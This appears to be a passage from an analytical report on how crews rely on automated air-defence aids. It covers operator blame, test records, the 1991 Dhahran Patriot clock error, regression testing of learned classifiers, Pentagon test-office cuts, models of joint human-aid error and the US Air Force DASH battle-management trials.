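Some of the model's requirements can nevertheless be ordered, because an inspector can see whether they are carried out. A captain can require the outgoing watch to name every faulty sensor and every friendly aircraft still in the air, and the incoming watch to repeat the list. A fleet commander can refuse to let a ship lead a group's air defence until it has trained with that group for a set number of days. Sailors' belief that they may contradict the captain cannot be ordered in the same way. It will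 probably depend on what happens to the first sailor who contradicts the captain and is wrong.

### Who answers for the decision

Blame affects reliance because operators may follow or reject a recommendation to protect their own careers. Let *q* be the operator's estimate of the chance that the aid is right, *A* the blame for accepting a wrong recommendation, and *R* the blame for rejecting a right one. An operator who wants only to avoid blame will reject the recommendation when *q* is below *A* / (*A* + *R*), by the same calculation as the rule for when to fire. If the two errors do equal harm, the operator should reject it whenever *q* is below 50 per cent.

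| Blame for a wrong rejection, compared with a wrong acceptance | Operator rejects only if the chance that the aid is right is below |
|---|---|
| Four times as much | 20% |
| The same | 50% |
| A quarter as much | 80% |

In the first row, an operator who thinks the aid has a 30 per cent chance of being right will still follow it, while in the last row an operator will reject an aid that is right three times out of four. The software is the same in both cases. A service's disciplinary habits could produce either result, even after years of improving displays and training.

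It is hard to say whether operators are usually blamed more for firing wrongly or for wrongly holding fire. Following the aid and the written procedure gives an operator a defence, as it did for the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003. An operator who overrules the aid and lets a missile through has no such defence. On the other hand, hitting a friendly aircraft brings an inquiry, while a crew that holds fire too often may never hear about it if the suspicious tracks turn out to be harmless. A commander can at least state in advance that inquiries will judge both errors by the evidence the operator had at the time, and weight them by the harm each could have been expected to do.

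Blame can also stop at the captain when more senior officers share responsibility. The *Gettysburg* investigation put most of the blame on the captain, but concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's equipment and proficiency. A captain can report a broken IFF system but cannot decide how long the group trains together. If only captains answer for such accidents, the people who can improve equipment and training have less reason to do so.

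The Navy has not said who received which penalty. Some press accounts report that the Navy "relieved" Hodges in January 2025, a word navies use for both dismissals and ordinary handovers. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) records that he had commanded since February 2023, and officials quoted in *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) said the change was on schedule. The captain of the *Truman*, by contrast, lost his command after his ship hit a merchant vessel.

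A senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved". Possible measures ranged from removing a sailor's watch qualification, pending requalification, to administrative procedures under military law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The official did not feel obliged to publish the results.

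Secrecy spares individuals from public shaming, and witnesses may speak more freely if they expect secrecy. But other crews cannot learn from a secret penalty, because they don't know whether the Navy punished people for staying silent, for missing the fault or for following the captain. The secrecy had also caused resentment before the report came out. Investigators found that details of the shootdown had reached social media because the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be correcting the problem or answering for it.

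An inquiry can also assign too little responsibility. ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) reports that the Army's inquiry into an Iranian attack on an American base in Kuwait on 1 March 2026 blamed nobody and recommended no discipline. The case involved enemy action, so it is only loosely comparable to friendly fire. Sparing people who made honest mistakes is sensible, but someone must still be responsible for fixing the problems the inquiry found.

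Learned aids will probably make blame harder to assign. If no written rule produced a wrong label, investigators cannot trace the error to a rule's author, so the operator is the easiest person to blame. An operator who rejected a correct output would be similarly exposed, unable to show what was suspicious about it. To protect both, a service could accept a specific piece of contrary evidence, stated aloud before the decision, as a sufficient defence for holding fire, even if the aid later proved right. Operators might then look for excuses to hold fire, so the rest of the crew would have to be able to check the evidence.

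## Testing, updating and learning from crews

An operator who holds fire against the aid's advice has a much stronger case if tests have shown that the aid often mislabels tracks of that kind. Operators seldom see enough of an accurate aid's failures to learn which tracks it mislabels. A crew can match its trust to the aid's ability only if someone has measured where the aid works and fails and told the crew.

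### What a performance record contains

The Army had done little testing of Patriot against aircraft before the 2003 Iraq war. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) mention a few flight tests with an intercept, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Many flights over Iraq during the war had features that none of the test aircraft had shown. Razin works at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that supports Pentagon testing, and Alexander works at the Pentagon's operational test office.

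A test with no errors only limits how high the true error rate is likely to be. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, the highest rate that remains plausible after an error-free test. If Patriot had correctly labelled all of 500 simulated aircraft, its error rate could still have been as high as 0.6 per cent, or about 250 wrong labels in the 41,000 sorties of the war's first month. To show that the rate was below one in 41,000, testers would have needed about 123,000 error-free trials that resembled the flights over Iraq.

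The table gives part of a hypothetical record for one aid. Clutter means unwanted radar echoes from the ground, the sea, weather or birds. The last column uses the same 5 per cent standard.

| Conditions | Friendly tracks tested | Labelled "hostile" | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little clutter, no jamming, all sensors working | 3,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Heavy clutter | 1,000 | 5 | 1% |
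| Jamming | 200 | 4 | 4.5% |
| IFF out of action | 100 | 0 | 3% |
| Jamming with IFF out of action | None | Not tested | Unknown |

The aid was right on 99.7 per cent of the 4,300 tracks. A crew that knows only this figure will trust the aid far too much under jamming, where it mislabelled one friendly track in 50. The row for IFF shows no errors, but it is based on so few trials that the true error rate could be higher than in heavy clutter.

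A full record also needs the opposite error, hostile tracks that the aid labels friendly, and separate figures for each type of threat. With five threat types, three levels of clutter, three of jamming and four sensor states, there are 180 combinations, and 300 trials of each would take 54,000 trials. Simulation can supply many of these, but gaps will remain, and marking them in the record takes little effort. Where a row is blank, the aid may still work, but the commander has a reason to choose a more cautious control mode until someone has tested it in those conditions.

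The record should also state what task the aid performs. Razin and Alexander warn that an aid can be 93 per cent accurate at a different task from the one the operator thinks it is doing. For example, it might correctly name the type of aircraft while the operator thinks the label shows whose aircraft it is.

### The clock error of 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, explains why.

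Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be next, it converted that count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision. This left a small error that grew the longer the computer ran, so the radar looked for the missile in slightly the wrong place.

| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
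| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the error was large enough to put an incoming missile outside the search area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20 per cent after the system had run for eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, and Patriot lost its target at a shift of 50 per cent, so officials could have calculated that this would happen after 20 hours. According to GAO, they did not do so because they assumed that nobody ran the system for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could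 cause a shift, but did not give a number of hours.

The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. GAO reports that the Army attributed the delay to the time needed to arrange wartime transport. Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) say the tape carrying the software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, before the attack. Both dates can be right if the tape took two days to get from its port of entry to the battery.

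The Israelis had the data because they attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had the same recorders but left them off because they feared the recorders might shut the system down without warning. That fear was understandable in a war, but without the recorders the Army had to depend on Israeli measurements of its own weapon.

A crew told to "restart every eight hours" could have tracked the Scud even with the old software. Engineers will rarely find such a clear cause for the errors of an aid built with machine learning, but they can measure how its accuracy changes with conditions and give crews specific figures.

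### Developers and users

The Dhahran failure is one of the examples in *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review* by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. He argues that military software accidents often begin years earlier, in the way armed forces buy and develop software. Under the traditional "waterfall" model, the military writes its requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and the people who will use it mostly see it during the final tests.

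Accidents can result when developers rarely meet operators. The developers tend to produce confusing displays and to miss hazards that depend on how people use the system, such as leaving it on for four days. When operators find a fault during the final tests, it may be too late or too expensive to correct.

Ding uses process tracing, which means following the decisions that led to an event and checking them against what each rival explanation predicts. The rival explanations are complexity, as in Perrow's normal accidents, and organisational culture, as in high-reliability theory. He deliberately chose accidents that other writers cite in support of these theories: the *Vincennes*, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and the 2017 collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain*, whose crew found its touch-screen steering hard to use. The software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of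 Kabul is his fourth case, and a success.

The crew of the *Vincennes* believed that a climbing airliner was descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, told Ding that he had argued in the 1970s for a display showing whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height. Without one, operators had to work this out by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. Unlike most of the developers, Jaffe had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

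RCA's managers had sensible objections, which Jaffe acknowledged. The screen had little room, more data might overload the crew, and the radar's beam made the rate hard to calculate. More contact with sailors might therefore not have produced the indicator, which in any case might not have saved the airliner.

Congress's auditors found that crews in Aegis sea trials could work out roughly when and from where the test threats would come. The auditors published their criticism three weeks after the airliner was shot down, but they had interviewed officials in 1987 and early 1988, before the shootdown, so hindsight can hardly have shaped the findings from those interviews.

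Ding cites the Defense Science Board's finding that Patriot had already performed poorly at identifying friendly aircraft in exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem. Ding also cites a more damaging point from Paul Scharre, that operational tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that killed the Tornado's crew. The Army neither corrected this fault nor included it in operator training, so crews were not told about at least one problem that testing had already found.

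Hawley blames a one-way procurement process in which developers think, in his words, that "when it's finished, it's finished". He told Ding that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for the panel, so soldiers had to use it. In his 2017 report, he wrote that by the time users test a system, developers have little freedom left to redesign it.

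### Complexity, culture or procurement

The three explanations overlap, and the *Vincennes* case shows how hard they are to separate. One reconstruction suggests that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. An operator who asked for the old number would have seen a descending aircraft. This looks like a normal accident, an unlucky interaction that nobody foresaw. But a researcher whom Ding interviewed said the risk was well known, and he argues the software should at least have alerted the operator to the change.

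The false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 fits the complexity explanation best, as Ding accepts. It arose when several Patriot radars operated close together. Developers could have talked to operators for years without learning of the problem, but a test with several batteries side by side might have revealed it.

Ding's case on culture is weaker. He doubts that experienced operators could have made the 2003 accidents much less likely, because they had so little time and information. Razin and Alexander write that the operators had the ability and the time to see that the tracks were not missiles, but had been trained to trust the system. In the Tornado case, the operators had about a minute, which was enough to ask one good question but not to check thoroughly, so each side overstates its case a little.

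Ding also writes that no improvement in the Army's culture could have prevented the Dhahran failure, but the audit evidence suggests otherwise. The Army got data from a user on 11 February and released a correction five days later, which is fast even by modern standards. The vague warning, the rejected recorders and the slow delivery were failures of the organisation that operated Patriot. The assumption about running times fits his argument much better, because the software's maintainers did not know how crews were using it.

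The military bought the software in all three of his accidents in the traditional way, but it also bought the software for most American weapons of the period that way, including many with no known accident. The only contrasting case is the Kabul software, whose developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. However, that software scheduled flights for a few weeks and never had to tell friend from enemy. The cases make it likely that distance from users contributes to accidents, but they do not show how many accidents closer contact would prevent.

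### The life of an update

Closer contact with users usually leads to more frequent updates, and each retraining of a machine-learning aid can introduce new errors as it corrects old ones.

Suppose crews report that a learned classifier often labels friendly drones hostile. Engineers first collect recordings of drone flights and establish what each track really was, because training on the aid's unchecked labels would teach the next version the same mistakes. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School project on air and missile defence, lists faulty, old or meaningless training data among the main risks. The engineers then retrain the model and run a regression test, which compares the old and new versions on the same tracks to see whether anything has got worse.

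In this illustration, the test set contains a typical month of friendly traffic.

| Friendly tracks | Number | Old version labels "hostile" | New version labels "hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning jets | 8,000 | 8 | 2 |
| Drones | 1,500 | 30 | 3 |
| Helicopters | 500 | 2 | 15 |
| All | 10,000 | 40 | 20 |

The update halves the number of errors, and the engineers would release it on average accuracy alone. But crews have learned to be suspicious when the aid labels a drone hostile and to accept its other labels. Suppose they catch 90 per cent of the errors on drones and 10 per cent of the rest. They would then miss about 16 wrong labels a month with the new version, up from 12 with the old one, which makes the defence more dangerous to its own side. The number rises because most of the errors are now on helicopters, whose labels the crews hardly check.

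If the crews know about the change and shift their attention to helicopters, only six wrong labels get through, and the update helps more than expected from the average. The engineers might also delay the release until they fix the helicopter errors, depending on how many helicopters are flying and how urgently the crews need the better drone labels.

Before release, some crews should try the new version in a simulator without being told which labels are wrong. This may show, for instance, that the new version takes two seconds longer to reach a stable label, which a test on recorded tracks could miss. Every crew then receives release notes that describe the changes in words they can act on, such as "This version labels about 3 per cent of friendly helicopters hostile, up from 0.4 per cent. Check them against the flight schedule." Crews practise the changed cases and recertify if the change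 is large enough.

Staff start monitoring the aid once it is in service. Razin and Alexander point out that a model can drift as the world moves away from its training data, even if nobody changes the software. Staff can find errors involving friendly aircraft by comparing the aid's logs with flight records. In peacetime they will learn almost nothing about how the aid handles hostile missiles, because there are no missiles to label, so they will still depend on tests for that evidence.

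If monitoring reveals a serious fault, the force must be able to restore the previous version. In 1991, installing a new version of Patriot's software meant shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours, so a unit under attack could not have changed versions casually. A rollback also brings back the old errors, which soldiers who joined after the update will never have seen, so crews need the old release notes with the old software. If the update enabled the aid to recognise a new enemy missile, rolling back also removes that protection.

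### Measuring trust and reliance

Trials should show whether crews rely on the aid appropriately. The easiest method is to ask them how much they trust it. Razin and Alexander report that researchers have proposed more than 60 questionnaires on trust in automation, robots and AI, and that their quality varies widely. Some give a single score. Others help to explain the score by asking separately about, for example, the system's competence and whether it shares the user's goals. Short questionnaires are suitable during a task and longer ones before or after it, though tired people answer carelessly.

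A questionnaire can measure only attitudes that people are aware of and willing to report. Razin and Alexander describe experiments in which people followed robots in simulated emergencies even after watching them make serious mistakes, and some did so without trusting the robot. An overloaded air defence operator might likewise truthfully report low trust while approving every shot.

Two crews could both rate their trust in the aid at four out of five, even though one rejects most wrong labels and the other accepts all of them. To tell them apart, testers can score acceptance and rejection separately, as in the sample training exercise. They can also record which evidence the operator opened, how long the decision took and whether anyone called a neighbouring unit.

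Behaviour can also be ambiguous, because a crew that accepts a wrong label may have trusted it or may have been too busy to check it. A crew that trusted the label needs practice with the aid's failures, while an overloaded crew needs more people or fewer tracks. The questionnaire helps distinguish these cases, and Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioural and physiological measures. They add that testers must give people enough time with the aid for trust to develop, so a single afternoon's trial will mostly measure first impressions.

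### Certifying systems

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 would involve testers and users earlier. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends placing operators with developers early in a programme and letting testers and operators help choose the performance measures, since a system with a good technical score may not perform well in the field. It also recommends that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI. Otherwise, a crew might treat a learned component as if it followed fixed rules.

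ARI proposes that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The developer would supply a model card, a standard document listing the tests done, the training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. This is close to a performance record, and the Pentagon would receive it while it can still demand changes. But a certificate describes one version of a learned aid, so it would have to be renewed after significant retraining. Testing before the contract also can't replace operational testing, because it can't include the crews who will later use the aid in its final form.

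Current Pentagon policy only partly reflects these ideas. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices from leading companies: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital models, and collecting feedback from users throughout. Policies for software programmes reflected some of these practices. Policies for major weapons and for the fast-track "middle tier" largely did not, and GAO says these two routes account for most spending on weapons.

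### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently assesses for the Pentagon whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included failed tests of an Army anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. According to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), his reason was that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were slowing the delivery of good weapons to troops. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

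The Pentagon's testing office shrank to 30 civilian posts and had grown back to 45 by January 2026. Sources differ on its original size. Military Times gives 126 authorised civilian posts, while the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, an earlier Military Times article (2025), gives 94 staff, including military personnel. In GAO's table, the groups for land and naval warfare fell from 34 posts to 13.

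The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Scrutiny fell by less than this suggests, because some of the removed programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The gap in oversight is clearer among fast-track programmes, where the office oversaw 15 of about 110 in February 2026.

Staff told the auditors that they now cover more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that this raises the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). They mentioned a gap in electronic warfare, which matters for an air defence aid because jamming is among the conditions that crews most need tests to cover. The warning comes from people whose office had just been cut, and Military Times notes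 that the auditors identified no fielded weapon with a hidden fault.

Hegseth argues for speed, saying that the Pentagon should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops who wait for a better aid are in danger too, as the soldiers at Dhahran were. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. If a new aid would prevent one loss a year, delaying it six months for extra testing would lead to half a loss on average. The testing is worth the delay only if it is expected to prevent more than half a loss, for example by having a better than even chance of finding a fault that would cause one.

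That comparison assumes that an army waits until testing ends to field the aid. It can instead field the aid early for the conditions that testers have covered, mark the others as untested and continue the trials. This gets most of the benefit of speed, but it requires more testers after fielding, and the reorganisation removed testers.

In a letter of 12 August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats in Congress asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, citing a provision in the 2026 defence act that requires an adequate budget for the office (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026). According to the letter, the order also ended IDA's contract support, and some staff lost access to its central store of test data for about two months.

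The letter also objected to the office removing its annual reports from its public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them, and that an official told another outlet that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is reasonable for a detailed performance record, since a list of the conditions in which an aid mislabels aircraft would show an enemy when to attack. But the annual reports were unclassified summaries, and many had been public for years, so adversaries have probably copied them already. American crews can still get the information through official channels. Allied crews who operate Patriot do not normally hold the card, and will depend on what the US government chooses to send them.

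## How supports change the effectiveness of the whole defence

An army has to measure the crew, the aid and the procedures together to find out how well the defence works. Even a full record of the aid's errors is not enough, because the crew corrects some of those errors and adds some of its own.

### Measures of effectiveness

Military evaluators distinguish measures of performance ("doing things right") from measures of effectiveness ("doing the right thing"). In their F-16 simulator study, Scielzo and Lin used this distinction, which they took from a 2012 Joint Staff handbook. They measured performance by the number of tracks a participant classified, and effectiveness by the accuracy of those classifications and by how often participants followed the system's recommendations. The last measure is doubtful, because the recommendations were misleading in some missions.

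Five measures cover most of what matters in air and missile defence: attackers that get through, friendly aircraft hit, interceptors used, decision time, and how long a crew can keep up its standard on watch. Decision time matters mainly through its effect on the others. For example, saving ten seconds helps a great deal if it leaves time for a second shot, but little if the first interceptor would have hit anyway.

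Suppose 20 missiles approach and each interceptor has an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying its target.

| Firing policy | Interceptors spent, on average | Missiles that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One interceptor at each missile | 20 | 4 |
| Two at each missile, fired together | 40 | 0.8 |
| One at each missile, then a second at any that survive | 24 | 0.8 |

The last policy looks best, but the crew needs time to see the result of the first shot and fire again. If a cross-check uses up that time, the crew must either fire 16 more interceptors or let about three more missiles through. The check may still be worth it when many friendly aircraft are flying.

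Any one of these measures is easy to improve at the expense of another. A battery that never fires hits no friendly aircraft and uses no interceptors, but it also stops no missiles. The Air Force went some way towards never firing when it withdrew Patriot's engagement authority in 2003.

Experiments omit endurance more often than any other measure. Scielzo and Lin's missions each lasted at most 15 minutes, so their results come from people who were still fresh.

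### When a crew improves on its aid

The rule for when a supervisor should review shots extends to everything an aid puts out. Let *a* be the aid's error rate, *d* the probability that the crew catches a wrong output, and *o* the probability that it rejects a correct one. The team makes an error if the aid is wrong and the crew misses it, or if the aid is right and the crew rejects it. The joint error rate is

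*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*o*.

Without the crew, the error rate would be *a*. The crew therefore helps only if

*ad* > (1 − *a*)*o*.

If an aid mislabels 50 of 1,000 tracks, a crew that catches 60 per cent of the wrong labels corrects 30 and misses 20. If the crew also rejects 2 per cent of the 950 correct labels, it adds 19 errors, making 39 in total, compared with 50 for the aid alone. The table gives this case and two others, all with illustrative numbers.

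| Aid's error rate (*a*) | Wrong outputs caught (*d*) | Correct outputs rejected (*o*) | Joint error rate | Compared with the aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.9% | Better |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 5.9% | Worse |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 2.4% | Worse |

The crew is equally skilled in the first and last rows, but it makes the better aid's results worse because there are fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to reject by mistake. With an aid that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a crew that catches 60 per cent of errors improves the results only if it rejects less than about 3.2 per cent of correct outputs. With an aid that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent.

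Training that makes crews generally more suspicious has limited value, because they catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. At an error rate of 5 per cent, each percentage-point rise in the share of correct outputs rejected cancels a 19-point rise in the share of errors caught. At an error rate of 1 per cent it cancels a 99-point rise, so general suspicion is almost certain to do harm.

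Suspicion works better when the crew directs it at ambiguous tracks. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 tracks are ambiguous and account for 40 of the aid's 50 errors. If the crew reviews only those 100, with the same skill as in the first row, about 27 errors remain instead of 39, for a tenth of the work. The crew has to know which tracks are ambiguous, which is a good reason to spend money on performance records and on training in the aid's weak spots.

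### What the model leaves out

The model counts every error equally. If *a* is the share of proposed shots aimed at friends, then out of every 1,000 proposed shots, the crew in the last row stops 6 wrong ones and almost 20 right ones. The crew makes more errors than the aid alone, but it still reduces total harm if hitting a friend is more than 3.3 times as bad as letting an attacker through.

The three quantities also affect one another. The review by Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias with highly accurate aids, so *d* may fall as *a* falls. Suppose a crew accepts an aid's outputs so readily that it catches only 20 per cent of errors and rejects only 0.1 per cent of correct outputs. If the aid is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the joint error is 0.9 per cent. This is slightly better than the aid alone and much better than the 2.4 per cent of the more vigilant crew, so a crew that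 seldom intervenes isn't necessarily doing a bad job.

Time pressure and fatigue change these rates during a watch. With *a* at 5 per cent and *o* at 2 per cent, the crew adds value only while it catches at least 38 per cent of the aid's errors. If the crew starts by catching 60 per cent and loses five percentage points an hour, it falls below that level after about four and a half hours. An army could measure the actual decline by inserting test tracks late in a simulated watch, and set the length of shifts accordingly.

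Linked errors are probably the most serious omission. A crew may catch 60 per cent of wrong labels in exercises because the instructors left enough evidence to find them. In service, a failed transponder or a bad data link can mislead both the aid and the crew, as faulty IFF and position reports misled the crew of the *Gettysburg*. For such failures, *d* could be close to zero, whatever the crew scored in training.

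### Reviews of human-AI performance

The model's main prediction fits a large body of experiments, though few of them are military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. Losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while gains were significantly greater in tasks that involved creating content.

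*AutoAnalysis* (2026), the team's automated October update, covers far more research. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average aided person did better than about 70 per cent of unaided people. But in the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That loss is larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may not be a real change.

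An army that gives an aid to crews who had none can therefore expect some improvement, but it should not assume that crews using a good aid will make better decisions than the aid would alone. The reviews' findings are averages over very different experiments, and over 90 per cent of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The reviews also do not isolate how much months of training or a good engagement procedure would add. An average over ordinary tasks is weak evidence about rare failures, which are a major reason for keeping a person at the console.

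The effect of an unreliable aid on speed is more relevant to air defence. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes a targeting simulation in which reliable automation significantly reduced decision time compared with manual work. With unreliable automation, people were slower than with reliable automation and not detectably faster than when working manually. The same paper cites a flight simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder, in which imperfect automation did more harm when it recommended a decision than when it only supplied information. If air defence crews respond similarly, a commander who doubts the aid's recommendations could turn them off and keep the track data on the screen.

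### Referring the doubtful tracks to a person

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) reports a Canadian experiment that tested a procedure for directing human attention. Volunteers classified moving objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile. They clicked on an object to see its speed, altitude, identification response and other data, then followed a printed decision tree. Used correctly, the tree identified 87 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly called 4.6 per cent of the others hostile. The automation used a simpler tree, for which the figures were 81 and 18 per cent.

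The first experiment measured how well people handled 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in two minutes. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model came fairly close to the results. In the model, a person takes 12 seconds per object and so finishes ten. The computer labelled the rest at random. By that model, a person with ten objects matches the tree's 87 and 4.6 per cent. With 15 objects, the person's figures worsen to about 75 and 20 per cent, and the automation is better on both measures. The random labels exaggerate the decline, because a real crew that ran out of time would more likely leave the aid's label in place.

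In the second experiment, the automation sorted batches of 30 objects and referred some to a person. The researchers set the penalty for missing a hostile object at 12 and the penalty for a false alarm at 8. Under a blind policy, the automation referred seven objects at random. Under an informed policy, it calculated the expected penalty for each object if it decided alone and if it referred the object to a person, given how many objects that person already had to handle. It then referred the objects for which referral would reduce the expected penalty most, rarely more than nine.

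The informed policy produced lower costs, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 10⁻¹²). The same people used the same automation under both policies and handled a similar number of objects, so the gain came from the procedure. This is one of the few experiments that separate the effect of a procedure from that of the aid.

The baseline was easy to beat because it chose tracks for review at random, which no army would do. The paper's computer simulations also included a harder comparison, in which the automation always referred the same number of tracks but chose them well. This did almost as well as letting the number vary, so a commander could give operators a steady workload with little loss of effectiveness.

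It is less clear how a real crew would perform. The researchers excluded anyone who classified fewer than 55 per cent of their objects, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment and one of 15 in the second, so the results describe people who could keep up. Participants also rested between rounds. They did not see the automation's own label, so the study could not show automation bias. A learned classifier would have to supply the probabilities that the fixed tree supplied here. If it gave a high probability to the wrong class for an unfamiliar aircraft, it would not refer the track to the operator.

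### The US Air Force trials

The best-known recent military comparisons come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. The experiments tested software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets. This work is related to air defence, but participants did not have to decide whether an incoming track was a missile or a friendly jet.

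Developers built the tools in a week or two and tried them with operators in a simulated battle. In the first trial, American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without the software and then similar scenarios with it (Henley, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, 2025). The second trial also compared people alone with people using the software (Department of War, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, 2025). The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected the data on performance and workload. The military news service DVIDS describes the third trial, which added British operators, in *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*. The planning times for the second trial come from a general's remarks in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans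 faster than humans can* (2025).

| Trial | Task | People alone | With the software, or the software's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permitted | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions; similar error rate |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; some not workable |
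| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a whole course of action | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool |

In the first trial, everyone did the unaided scenario first, so the result combines the effect of the software with the effect of practice. Half the crews should have started with the software. The sevenfold gain is probably too large for practice alone to explain, but it is unknown how much the software contributed.

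Accounts of the second trial give very different speed gains. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain by comparing plans produced per second. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that runs the trials, as describing a 16-fold gain. The two figures probably measure different things. Neither necessarily shows how soon a commander could act, because someone still has to read the plans. If an officer needs one minute to check each of the ten plans, the process takes just over ten minutes, which is less than twice as fast as the humans' 16 minutes.

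The volume of output makes it harder to check the recommendations. The Department of War reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Reading the solutions to a single problem would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each. The department also says that the software was as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that the errors were subtle, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Officers are more likely to miss such errors when they skim.

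The third trial has the most striking numbers but also the most caveats, many of which Ohlund raised himself in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems, including space and electronic warfare, under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 97 per cent figure comes from the best of several tools, so part of it may be luck. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operations, and that generating plans is one of 13 steps towards an order.

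The 97 per cent figure also depended on a lot of human preparation. The company behind the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form the software could use. The operators had about 20 pages to read and often forgot or misremembered the contents. Some of the tool's advantage therefore came from this preparation, and the operators might also have done better with a well-organised summary.

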